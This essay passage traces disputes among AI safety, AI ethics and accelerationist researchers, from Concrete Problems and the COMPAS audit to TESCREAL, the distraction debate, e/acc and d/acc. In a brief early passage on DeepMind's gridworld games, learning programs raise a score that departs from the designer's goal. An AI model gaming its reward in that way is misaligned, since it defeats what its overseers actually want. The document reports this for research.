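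Restating safety problems in machine-learning terms also helped separate the research from earlier discussion of AI risk. Olah (2016), announcing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called most of that discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". The paper's survey of related efforts puts MIRI and Bostrom's institute in a "futurist community", and also includes people who verify aircraft software. The "futurist" label described MIRI's work reasonably well, but it also implied that machine-learning researchers could study safety without becoming futurists.

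DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned several of the problems into small grid-based games in which the score given to the program can differ from what the designer wants. Two standard learning algorithms became good at raising that score but failed the games where it differed from the designer's goal. This was unsurprising, since nothing in the algorithms addressed the difference, but the games gave researchers a common set of tests.

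### What MIRI thought the field had lost

MIRI was at first open to the new approach, and in May 2016 half of its team moved to an agenda based on machine learning (MIRI, 2016). But it described its older agenda and "Concrete Problems" as having opposite starting points. The older agenda began with the long-term problems that people understood least, because those were most likely to change the whole picture, while "Concrete Problems" began with those that were easiest to connect to existing research.

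Two years later MIRI was more doubtful. In *2018 update our new research directions* (2018), its executive director, Nate Soares, writes that even major progress on the robustness of current systems would leave an advanced system of the same kind too opaque to align (give reliably safe goals). MIRI wanted "deconfusion", by which it meant becoming able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. Soares also thought much of the field's work was really outreach, because people were choosing technical problems partly to draw others in.

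Yudkowsky put the complaint more harshly in *AGI Ruin* (2022), writing that almost everyone in the field was working on problems "on which they can appear to succeed". He had a point about incentives, since researchers need publications and tractable problems provide them. But every science has the same incentive, and it does not show that the tractable problems were the wrong ones. MIRI's alternative was also hard for outsiders to assess. In 2018 it stopped publishing most of its results, partly because it feared they would help people build more capable AI, and Soares conceded that the case for its progress rested mostly on abstract arguments. At the end of 2020 MIRI reported that the new programme had gone worse than hoped, and it began to move people off it.

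### AI ethics starts from discrimination

While AI safety was moving towards computer science, other researchers were asking whom existing software harmed. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI ethics to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published "Bias in Computer Systems", which discussed airline booking software that favoured the flights of the airlines that owned it. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney found that online searches for names common among black Americans were more likely to bring up advertisements suggesting an arrest record.

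Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt started a regular meeting for this work in December 2014 with a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency at a leading machine-learning conference. The subject became famous in May 2016, a month before "Concrete Problems", when ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, published an analysis of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. Its reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among people who did not reoffend, the tool had rated 44.9 per cent of black defendants as higher risk, against 23.5 per cent of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 47.7 per cent of white defendants as lower risk, against 28.0 per cent of black defendants.

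Northpointe, the company behind the tool, answered that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending regardless of race. Both sides' calculations were correct. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in one group reoffend and 20 of 100 in another. In each group, a tool flags 60 per cent of the reoffenders, and 60 per cent of the people it flags reoffend, so it looks equally accurate for both.

- In the first group it flags 30 reoffenders and 20 others, so 20 of the 50 people who would not have reoffended (40 per cent) get a false alarm.
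- In the second it flags 12 reoffenders and 8 others, so 8 of 80 (10 per cent) do.

Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and two co-authors proved that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable when the groups' rates differ, unless the predictions are perfect. Improving the algorithm therefore cannot settle which error to equalise. Somebody has to decide who should bear the mistakes, and whether arrest records, which depend on where the police patrol, are a fair measure of crime.

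In "Gender Shades" (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed how outsiders could audit a product without seeing its code. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, classified them by skin tone, and asked three commercial systems to label each face male or female. The error rates for darker-skinned women were 20.8 per cent for Microsoft's system, 34.5 per cent for Face++'s and 34.7 per cent for IBM's, while no system's error rate for lighter-skinned men was above 0.8 per cent. An average would have hidden this problem, since Microsoft's overall accuracy was nearly 94 per cent. Breaking the results down by skin tone alone would also have obscured much of it, because Face++ mislabelled under 1 per cent of darker-skinned men.

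In 2019 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test. The three companies in the first audit had greatly reduced their errors on darker-skinned women, while Amazon's system, which that audit had left out, got 31 per cent of them wrong. This is decent evidence that a public audit can change a product, though weaker than an experiment would provide, because nobody knows how Amazon's system performed earlier.

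"Gender Shades" appeared at the first conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency, in New York in February 2018. The conference grew out of the workshops and was later renamed FAccT. The same month, two professional societies, the AAAI and the ACM, held the first conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) in New Orleans. At these conferences, a measured disparity, a legal analysis or an account of the people affected could count as a research result.

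Much of the work that followed concerned documentation. Gebru and her colleagues proposed datasheets that record how a dataset was collected and what it leaves out. Margaret Mitchell and her colleagues proposed model cards, which report a system's accuracy for different groups. Others thought better measurement did not address the main problem if a tool that seemed fair served an unjust purpose. They mainly asked whether anyone should use the system at all, and who had a say in that decision.

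The two agendas could treat the same fault differently. To illustrate distributional shift, Amodei and colleagues suggested building a speech recogniser that could detect its own uncertainty, and testing it on noisy and accented speech. They treated an accent as an example of unfamiliar input. A researcher at FAccT would more likely have asked whose accents were missing from the training data and what happened to those people when the system failed.

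### Bender's objection to the word "schism"

When journalists asked about a schism between AI safety and AI ethics, Bender (2023) rejected the premise in *Talking about a ‘schism’ is ahistorical*. She wrote that a schism happens to "something that once was a whole and now is broken apart" (reprinted in the technology digest OODA Loop).

AI safety came out of transhumanism and later effective altruism, while AI ethics came out of social science, law, philosophy and work on discrimination. Their divide was not a schism in the sense of a split within a shared parent body, and they had no common founding text to dispute. Roytburg and Miller do call the gap a schism, but they mean that the two groups seldom write papers together, and their data begin in 2020, too late to show a common past.

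Machine learning seems better described as a shared setting for the two communities than as a parent community from which they split. Both met at its conferences, and Google employed prominent members of each, but if that made it their parent, any two specialisms in machine learning that stopped talking would count as a schism. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas describe the groups as "two overlapping communities", which is compatible with separate origins. The groups overlapped early on. Francesca Rossi, who helped organise the Puerto Rico conference, and Huw Price, who attended it, were both among the chairs of the first AIES.

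Bender's history is sounder than her description of the other side. In the same passage, she attributes worry about AI to "fantasies" and credits her own side with addressing "actual harms". This is also boundary work, and a community's origins cannot show whether its worries are fantasies.

### Attempts to soften the near-term and long-term distinction

People who wanted to reconcile the groups often said they differed in whether they focused on near-term or long-term problems. In 2018 Seth Baum called the factions "presentists" and "futurists", and suggested that they had more in common with each other than with researchers who build AI for its intellectual interest and don't think much about society. In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that dividing the subject this way was a mistake, because near-term and long-term problems are connected.

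Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, went further and took the distinction apart. They found that writers used it for at least four things, each a matter of degree:

- Capabilities: whether to study today's systems or much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether to study immediate effects or effects far in the future.
- Certainty: whether to prefer well-understood problems or accept speculative ones.
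- Extremity: whether to consider harms of every size or give priority to the largest.

Considering these separately reveals questions that belong to neither camp. For example, an algorithm already in use might entrench inequality for generations, which combines present capabilities with long-term impacts. Separating them also clarifies some disputes. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni had answered Bostrom with a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the real disagreement was about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem now. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had raised that issue when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

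These proposals had two weaknesses. They came mainly from one side, since all five authors worked at institutes with ties to research on existential risk. And none of the four dimensions covers power, so two researchers could agree on all of them and still disagree about whether a company should be allowed to define what "safe" means for the people its product affects.

### Did respectability produce stricter splinter groups?

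Niebuhr's theory predicts that when a movement accommodates itself to society, its most demanding members break away. AI safety did much of its accommodating in 2015 and 2016, and the rationalist community around LessWrong did produce some very demanding groups. Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* counts perhaps half a dozen. Brennan, a rationalist, interviewed ten people connected with such groups, including some friends and former partners. These ties gave Brennan unusual access, but the sample is small and close-knit.

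Three of the groups were quite unlike each other. Black Lotus was a camp at the Burning Man festival with a belief system based on a role-playing game. Leverage Research was an organisation that aimed to explain all of human psychology, and some of its members came to fear demons. The Zizians are a loose group of vegan anarchist transhumanists with links to six violent deaths.

Some of Brennan's findings do fit the prediction. Newcomers who had read Yudkowsky's essays came hoping for an authority who would remake them and give them a part in saving humanity, but they found a fairly ordinary social scene. One interviewee thought that established members had stopped helping struggling newcomers once their own lives were in order, though Brennan was not sure this was true. Pitchford and colleagues describe a similar pattern in ageing sects.

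The timing makes it hard to attribute these groups to AI safety's growing respectability. Leverage began in 2011, well before the field became respectable, and its founder, Geoff Anders, appears in the Future of Life Institute's group photograph from Puerto Rico. Brennan's interviewees mostly blamed the groups' beliefs, which isolation and endless conversations about each other's minds made worse. Many members also had nowhere else to go. None of these causes depends on whether companies like Google publish safety research. The Zizians come closest to a sect in the sociological sense, because they used an obscure version of decision theory, one of MIRI's subjects, to conclude that one should always escalate when threatened.

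MIRI is a better candidate for the strict remnant. As the field around it grew friendlier to mainstream computer science, MIRI gave up outreach, kept its results private and set aside closed rooms where researchers could think without worrying about being overheard. It knew this would make it harder to hire, raise money and get outside feedback. In Stark and Bainbridge's terms, it chose more separation. But MIRI was there first, and the newer researchers moved away from its approach, so the prediction is at best half right.

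The high-demand groups did serious harm to people but had little effect on research. Their ideas are not among the five problems in "Concrete Problems", nor among the achievements MIRI listed in 2018. Jessica Taylor, who led the writing of MIRI's machine-learning agenda and knew people in two of the groups, told Brennan that rationalists "do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities". Brennan noticed that groups tended to stay healthy when they did work that outsiders could check, such as programming or writing for publication. Even at Leverage, the teams with practical goals did better, including one launching a cryptocurrency.

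## 2020 to 2023: ethics and safety researchers quarrel in public

The first of these quarrels was between a researcher and her employer, and had very little to do with AI safety. In 2020 Timnit Gebru, one of the leaders of Google's Ethical AI team, was writing a paper with Emily Bender and others about large language models, programs that learn to predict text from large collections of writing. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* whether these models could be too big. Google's BERT had 340 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) in 2019. Two years later Switch-C had 1.6 trillion, over 4,000 times as many.

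Part of their case was environmental. They cited an estimate that training one model with an automated search for the best design emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. They also asked whose words the models learn from. OpenAI collected the training text for GPT-2 by following links posted on Reddit, and in a 2016 survey 67 per cent of American Reddit users were men. Collecting more text in the same way does not correct this imbalance, and the collection soon becomes too large to document.

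Bender and colleagues called a language model a "stochastic parrot" because it strings words together by probability "without any reference to meaning". Readers supply the meaning themselves, and may trust fluent text even though no one is accountable for it. In one case they cite, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

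The paper also addressed what researchers should study. Bender and colleagues found that about 26 per cent of the papers they sampled from three language-technology conferences cited BERT, and they thought much of this work was aimed at beating tests that did not really measure understanding. They wanted researchers to collect only as much data as they could document, and to consider who might be harmed before starting a project. Their suspicion that bigger models were a dead end has held up less well than their warnings about harm, because bigger models kept becoming more capable.

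### Gebru leaves Google

Google required its researchers to submit papers for internal review, and the two sides give different accounts of this paper's review. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* prints an email from each side.

Gebru wrote that she had sent the draft to more than 30 researchers and had told Google's public relations and policy staff about the project before she began writing. For two months they only asked her for updates. Then her manager's manager called a meeting at a few hours' notice and told her to retract the paper by the following week. Her manager could read her the objections from a confidential document, but she was not allowed to know who had written it. She sent a detailed response, but by her account nobody engaged with it.

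Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, told staff that reviewers had received the paper one day before its deadline instead of the required two weeks, and that it had gone to the conference before they replied. He said it ignored too much relevant research, such as work on making large models more efficient and less biased. The published version cites work on smaller and more efficient models, but its footnotes include web pages accessed in January 2021, after the dispute, so it does not reliably show what the reviewers read.

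Gebru and Google disagree about whether she resigned. Gebru had set conditions for staying. According to Dean, one was that Google name everyone it had consulted about the paper. Fortune (2020) reported that she told Bloomberg she had offered to leave after a transition period if the company would not address her concerns. Google refused her conditions and ended her employment immediately, citing an email in which she had told colleagues on an internal list to stop writing documents about diversity because it made no difference. Dean called this accepting her resignation, while Gebru said Google had fired her. When Data Center Dynamics covered the case, nobody had published the email containing her conditions, so outsiders could not check its wording.

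According to MIT Technology Review (2020), over 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition against the dismissal by 15 December. The paper came out at FAccT the following March. Bender (2021) later named seven contributors in a talk, but the paper lists only four, including "Shmargaret Shmitchell", evidently Margaret Mitchell.

Sani and Reicher's account of schism partly fits Gebru's departure. They expect a lack of voice to push people out of a group, and Gebru complained of being "blocked from adding your voice to the research community". But Gebru, a leading member of the ethics community, left a company, and the community itself did not divide. Many of its other members concluded that a company could not be trusted to judge research on its own products.

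### What Gebru could do outside Google

Exactly a year after her departure, Gebru opened the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Foundations gave it an initial $3.7 million, according to The Next Web's *Can Timnit Gebru's new lab challenge big tech's control over AI research?* (2021). She told Wired that she wanted to show another model "instead of fighting from the inside" (quoted in SiliconANGLE's *AI researcher Timnit Gebru launches Distributed AI Research Institute*, 2021). She may not have had much choice, since she told the Associated Press that she expected many large technology companies to blacklist her (published in Fortune, 2022).

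Timnit Gebru's clearest gain from leaving Google was that she could criticise large language models without permission from a company that builds them. "Stochastic Parrots" is the only research of hers that Google is on record as trying to stop. Google might have allowed her institute's work on other topics, but had little reason to reward it.

Communications of the ACM's *Finding an Alternate Way Forward with AI*, an interview with Gebru and her colleague Alex Hanna, describes the work of two DAIR researchers. Raesetje Sefala built a dataset of images for studying how the segregation of South African neighbourhoods has changed since apartheid. Gebru says such work is very hard to publish in machine learning, where reviewers ask whether a method generalises. Milagros Miceli studied the people who label data for AI companies, including Syrian refugees in Bulgaria who were given instructions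 in English although most spoke Arabic. DAIR was independent of Google but still relied on money from foundations, and Gebru said she wanted other income so that she would not have to cater to them.

### Two open letters in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Over 30,000 people signed, according to *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024).

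Bender, Gebru and their co-authors published a reply criticizing the letter within days, although it cited their paper and they too had asked the field to stop building ever larger models. They objected that the letter dwelt on hypothetical machines while companies were already exploiting workers, taking people's data and gathering power. They wanted rules that would make companies disclose what they trained their models on and answer for the results. Both groups' proposals would have slowed the industry down, but Bender and Gebru's group feared the companies themselves, rather than a machine the companies could not control, as the signatories did.

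In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not call for a pause, so the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could sign it and keep building AI. A 2025 statement, by contrast, called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

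Those signatures did much to convince critics that talk of extinction served the companies' interests. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editors of *Nature*, who wrote in June that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the technology industry, called existential risk "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story".

### The TESCREAL argument

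Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went further and attacked the ideologies behind the worry. Their acronym TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to how our actions affect the distant future. The term spread in the quarrels of 2023, and they set out the argument in a 2024 paper.

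They say these movements share members and ideas, and that their hope of producing a superior kind of human comes from twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that the wish to build AGI grew out of this hope and retains eugenicists' contempt for people considered inferior. In their view, AI safety researchers and accelerationists belong to one project and disagree only about how to carry it out. Torres expects the safety researchers to join the race to build AGI as soon as they think they can control the result.

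The mathematician Olle Häggström, who places himself mostly on the safety side, accepts some of this. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), he grants that the heads of the leading laboratories profess concern for safety while racing ahead, and that until about 2022 safety researchers hardly dared to suggest slowing down. But he calls much of the historical argument "grievance archaeology". He also accuses Gebru and Torres of quoting the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as saying that superhuman AI was a more serious threat than bias, while leaving out his remark that bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently".

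Other critics, some outside AI safety, object that the acronym merges distinct ideas. Bristow and colleagues add that a field can have objectionable origins and still develop in a valuable direction. They borrow the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a concept, such as justice, and people's particular conceptions of it. The concept of AI safety is broader than the conception in which AGI is humanity's destiny, so someone can reject that destiny and still want powerful systems to be safe.

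Shared origins do not settle whether advanced AI would be dangerous, but Gebru and Torres also make an argument that does not depend on history. They argue that engineers can test a system built for a specific task, but that no test could establish that AGI is safe because nobody has defined what it is for. They therefore urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks. Some AI safety researchers could accept that advice without agreeing with their claims about eugenics.

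### Does existential risk distract from present harms?

The commonest complaint in 2023 was the distraction argument, the claim that attention to existential risk takes attention and money from present harms. Critics usually stated it in a sentence. Written out, it needs three premises:

1. There is a fixed pool of attention and money for the dangers of AI.
2. Concern about existential risk causes some of that pool to move away from work on present harms.
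3. The work that loses is worth more than the work that gains.

Häggström doubts that the pool of attention is fixed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a parliament spends 100 hours a year on AI, 80 on present harms and 20 on existential risk. If the time spent on existential risk grows to 50 hours and the total stays the same, only 50 hours remain for present harms. But if alarm about existential risk leads the parliament to spend 160 hours on AI, with the same 50 on existential risk, 110 remain for present harms. Present harms get more time only if the total grows by more than the time spent on existential risk does.

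Some of the things ethics and safety researchers compete for are fixed, at least in the short run, such as sessions at a summit or seats on an advisory board. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risks dealt with subjects close to existential risk, and one dealt with democracy, rights and fairness. Public interest in AI, however, can grow by drawing attention from other subjects, such as football or tax policy.

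*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found little support for the causal claim. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the March letter.) Critics had said that talk of extinction fuels investment. Investment in generative AI did rise nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the alarm. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks. These examples are evidence against a takeover of the whole agenda, but weaker evidence against smaller losses, which Swoboda and colleagues concede are possible.

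The best direct test of the causal claim is an experiment on public opinion. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) preregistered their hypotheses before collecting data from 10,800 people in three online surveys. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants, and the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons. The third repeated the main measures of the first two with 4,800 Americans.

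Participants were divided into four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with their opening lines, one group on AI's existential risks, one on its immediate risks and one on its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

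The existential headlines did make people more worried about catastrophe. In the first study they raised AI's perceived capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and in the third by 0.25. The effects of the same headlines on ratings of immediate harms are what bear on distraction:

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
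| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

After a correction for testing many hypotheses at once, only the +0.18 was clearly different from zero, and it is the opposite of what distraction would predict. The −0.42 is in the direction distraction would predict, but it just missed the usual threshold for significance (adjusted *p* = 0.051), and the larger third study did not reproduce it. Participants in every group of that study also thought immediate harms from AI were more likely than existential ones, and that AI was more capable of causing them.

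This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make ordinary people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. But participants could rate both dangers 9 out of 10 in the table, while an editor with one front page or a minister with one bill has to choose. The participants were also members of the public, not funders or regulators, and they read a few headlines only once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. Hoes made a more careful claim than the one in her paper's title when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

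In a 2023 review, Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance, asked what happened to AI ethics after existential risk became news that spring. Häggström cites the review, as do Swoboda and colleagues. President Biden's executive order on AI in October dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. Google searches for most ethics organisations and their leaders held steady or rose.

Funding for AI ethics work also continued. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million over three years, and in August 2023 it gave another $1.1 million over two, a higher yearly rate. It also gave $1.33 million to Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies pledged over $200 million for work on present harms.

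These trends rule out a collapse, but they cannot show what AI ethics would have received if nobody had been talking about extinction. ChatGPT raised interest in all AI topics, so ethics could have grown, but by less than it otherwise would have. Foundations also take months or years to change their priorities. Neither Grunewald's figures nor the experiment can show who most influenced the wording of a law.

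The premise about value matters most, and nobody can test it with a survey. If existential risk isn't real, work on it is wasted, even if nothing else suffers. If there is a serious chance that AI will kill everyone, moving some effort away from present harms might be right, even if those harms are grave. People therefore have to judge how large the risk is before calling it a distraction, and the two sides had disagreed about that from the start. Grunewald came to think that the argument over distraction was also diverting attention.

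Values also matter, because two people who agree on how likely each risk is could still rank the work differently. Bristow and colleagues describe the safety agenda as broadly utilitarian, aiming to protect the greatest number of people, including future ones, and the ethics agenda as giving priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens.

### Misunderstanding or power?

When Häggström's essay appeared as a book chapter, its abstract described the perceived conflict as "based mostly on misunderstandings". The main misunderstanding he has in mind is the belief in a fixed pool. He also blames the label "long-term", since many researchers now expect the dangerous systems within ten years. He thinks safety researchers add to the confusion by appealing to people who will live thousands of years from now, and says it would be simpler to point out that everyone alive today is in danger.

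Häggström had expected to find each camp telling the other to be quiet, but he found that the ethics side did so far more often. He offers some psychological explanations, for example that researchers who joke about the *Terminator* films at the start of every talk may come to believe that the whole subject is silly. He admits that this is the most speculative part of the essay. It is also the least convincing, because one could as easily invent psychological explanations for why people believe in the danger.

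The ethics side offers a plainer explanation based on money and power. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* treats effective altruism and effective accelerationism as two covers for the same self-interest. Believers in both expect an immensely powerful AI soon, which leaves little room to discuss underpaid workers, biased software or artists' rights. The essay calls this "incredibly convenient" for the people who stand to profit, though it acknowledges that some effective altruists live modestly and give a lot away.

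Bristow and colleagues list ways that talk of extinction can help a company. It makes the product sound powerful, which attracts recruits and investors. It can lead to rules that small competitors cannot afford to follow, or that exempt any system not thought capable of causing extinction. They also report the complaint that some companies that punished employees for warning about present harms now invest heavily in AI safety, or say they do.

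This could explain the asymmetry that puzzled Häggström, since people who think they are losing a contest for influence have more reason to complain about how it is shared. The explanation is limited because a claim can be useful to a company and also true, and because, as Swoboda and colleagues point out, frightening the public is a risky way to avoid regulation. If Häggström is right, better evidence and clearer language should calm the dispute, but if the conflict is about power, they will do little until ethics researchers have more say over what companies build. As a first step, some ethics researchers would accept an admission from safety researchers that talk of extinction benefits technology companies whether or not the danger is real.

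### How two camps form out of many views

Bristow and colleagues think that describing the field as two camps is part of the problem. People who work on AI disagree about many questions, including whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether releasing powerful models openly is dangerous, and whether AI companies are undemocratic. Many hold combinations of views that fit neither stereotype.

One account of how conflict grows relies on what political scientists call sorting, in which people's opinions on separate questions line up until one answer predicts the rest. For example, 100 researchers might answer two questions, whether existential risk is serious and whether regulators should concentrate on bias. At first, each of the four combinations of answers has 25 people, so 50 people agree with each camp on one question. After sorting, 45 people hold one camp's pair of answers, 45 hold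 the other's, and only 10 are mixed. Each question still divides the group evenly and nobody has become more extreme, but far fewer people partly agree with both camps.

Those people could explain each side to the other, and their criticism carried weight because it was unexpected. Bristow and colleagues call such a critic a "surprising validator". Without such people, opponents are easier to stereotype, and any majority is less likely to include members of each minority, so its mistakes last longer. Disagreement about AI can then turn into what Bristow and colleagues call "high conflict", a fight between us and them. They advise researchers to say openly when the other side is right, and to test disputed claims where they can. They also suggest that institutions assign different dangers to different teams, so that colleagues need not agree on which is worst.

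Their description of sorting is plausible, but they do not measure how sorted AI researchers were. Opinions can vary widely within two groups that seldom work together, and researchers began to count hostile and friendly exchanges in published papers only in 2025 and 2026. The essay itself contains some evidence of the tension. Bristow and colleagues withheld several references to protect the people involved, and thanked the researchers who commented on their drafts without naming any of them.

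## 2022 to 2025: accelerationists organise and gain power

While ethics and safety researchers argued over which AI dangers should take priority, a third group was forming that thought the other two were holding back progress. In May 2022 an anonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos introduced "effective accelerationism" (e/acc), a name that plays on effective altruism. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* recounts that several people replied by asking what e/acc was. Beff Jezos was the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and founder of a computer-hardware company.

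### From thermodynamics to a duty

That summer, Verdon, writing as Beff Jezos, gave the movement a basis in physics in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. He started from "dissipative adaptation", the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter driven by an outside energy source tends to arrange itself to absorb and disperse more energy. Verdon took this to mean that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy. In his account, life does this, intelligent life does it better, and companies and states do it on a larger scale. He concluded that people should follow the "will of the universe" and help civilisation grow.

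The word "exponentially" comes from a real result, the Crooks fluctuation theorem. It compares the probability of a process with the probability of its exact reverse:

P(forward) / P(reverse) = exp(Δ*S* / *k*)

Here Δ*S* is the entropy the process produces and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. A process that produces 10*k* of entropy is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. But Verdon has to compare one future with another, and the theorem alone is not enough for that. Suppose a second process with the same starting point produces 12*k* and is therefore about 163,000 times as likely as its own reverse. If its reverse is 100 times less likely than the first process's reverse, the second process is about 14 times less likely than the first, even though it produces more entropy. How easily a process starts also matters. A sheet of paper would produce a lot of entropy by burning, but it can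 lie in a drawer for centuries without catching fire.

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on e/acc's physics, describes the idea at the movement's core as a "simple and powerful principle" that favours ever more complex and intelligent life. Even if there were such a principle, it wouldn't determine what anyone should do. A reader of Verdon's notes imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the ecosystem. To derive a duty from the principle, Verdon needs a premise about value, perhaps that a universe with more intelligence is better, no matter who has it. Some people believe that, but others can reject it while accepting all of the physics. The claim that growth is inevitable is also in tension with the urgency of promoting it, since inevitable growth wouldn't need help.

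Verdon wrote that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biological life and that intelligence must move into other materials to reach the stars. He dismissed the worry that our successors might be unconscious "zombies", arguing without evidence that conscious minds would outcompete them. Yudkowsky held a similar view in 1998 but gave it up when he concluded that a powerful optimiser could pursue any goal.

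### The case that does not need physics

Verdon's objections to regulators are better and do not depend on thermodynamics. He argues that officials use simple models of a complicated economy, that information reaches them late and distorted, and that corruption at the top affects everyone below. He would rather let many people try many things, and in support he cites Fisher's theorem, a result in genetics. As he states it, a population's average fitness changes in proportion to how much fitness varies among its members.

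The analogy works reasonably well for ordinary products. If a hundred firms try a hundred designs and ninety fail, customers keep the other ten. But selection works only if people survive the failures and can learn from them. If one design in the hundred could kill everyone, more variety makes it more likely that somebody builds it.

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the investor Marc Andreessen (2023) argued that technology is the only lasting source of growth. He borrowed the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument that central planning fails because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people close to the buyer. He also expected AI to prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and pandemics, so he argued that slowing it down "will cost lives" and called such deaths a form of murder.

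The harm from delaying advanced AI is real, and it can be compared with the risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would prevent 5 million of those deaths, a law that delayed it by four years would lead to 20 million deaths. With 8 billion people alive, the delay would save as many lives in expectation if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.25 percentage points (20 million ÷ 8 billion). If AI would prevent every death, the same delay would lead to 240 million deaths and would have to lower the risk by 3 percentage points to save as many. This comparison counts only people alive today, so it requires no view about future generations. The result depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk, and Andreessen's manifesto contains no estimate of that.

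Andreessen also cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 per cent of its value. He takes this as proof that innovation is philanthropic, since the rest goes to everybody else. The finding is a good reason not to judge a technology by its makers' profits. But harms can fall on outsiders too, and a company that doesn't pay for them has too little reason to prevent them.

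His best historical example is nuclear power. He blames the precautionary principle for stopping the construction of plants that would have supplied clean energy. The principle is roughly the rule that a new technology should wait until someone shows it to be safe. The people harmed by a decision to block a plant are hard to identify, so regulators seldom hear from them.

The manifesto lists enemies, which Andreessen says are bad ideas, not bad people. They include "existential risk", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "sustainability". He therefore put the existential risk and tech ethics communities, which had spent most of 2023 attacking each other, into a single "demoralization campaign". Verdon's pseudonym is first on his list of "patron saints", though the two men want different futures. Andreessen expects machines to keep working for people and would like the population to reach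 50 billion, while Verdon calls himself a post-humanist. Andreessen also denies that his outlook is utopian or political, which Meyer (2023) disputes in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*.

### Buterin would accelerate defence

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered Andreessen that November, days after OpenAI's board failed to remove its chief executive. In *My techno-optimism*, a reply that Fortune (2023) put at 10,000 words, he agreed that delaying technology is very harmful but thought AI was different enough from other technologies to deserve unusual care.

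He called his alternative d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration" (Buterin, 2025). "Differential" means choosing which technologies to speed up, and he favours those that make it easier to protect people than to harm them. An air filter, for instance, removes a virus whether it came from an animal or a laboratory, and gives its owner no power over anyone else. His other examples include open-source vaccines, secure software and Community Notes, which X users write to correct misleading posts.

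Buterin disagrees with people who want a decentralised version of e/acc, which would spread power widely but would not favour defence. He argues that where attack is easier than defence, a catastrophe may follow, or frightened people may accept a permanent ruler who promises to protect them. He is equally wary of safety plans that rely on central control, because the danger often comes from the centre. Unchained quotes his complaint that both sides have too many plans to give a small group "extreme and opaque power".

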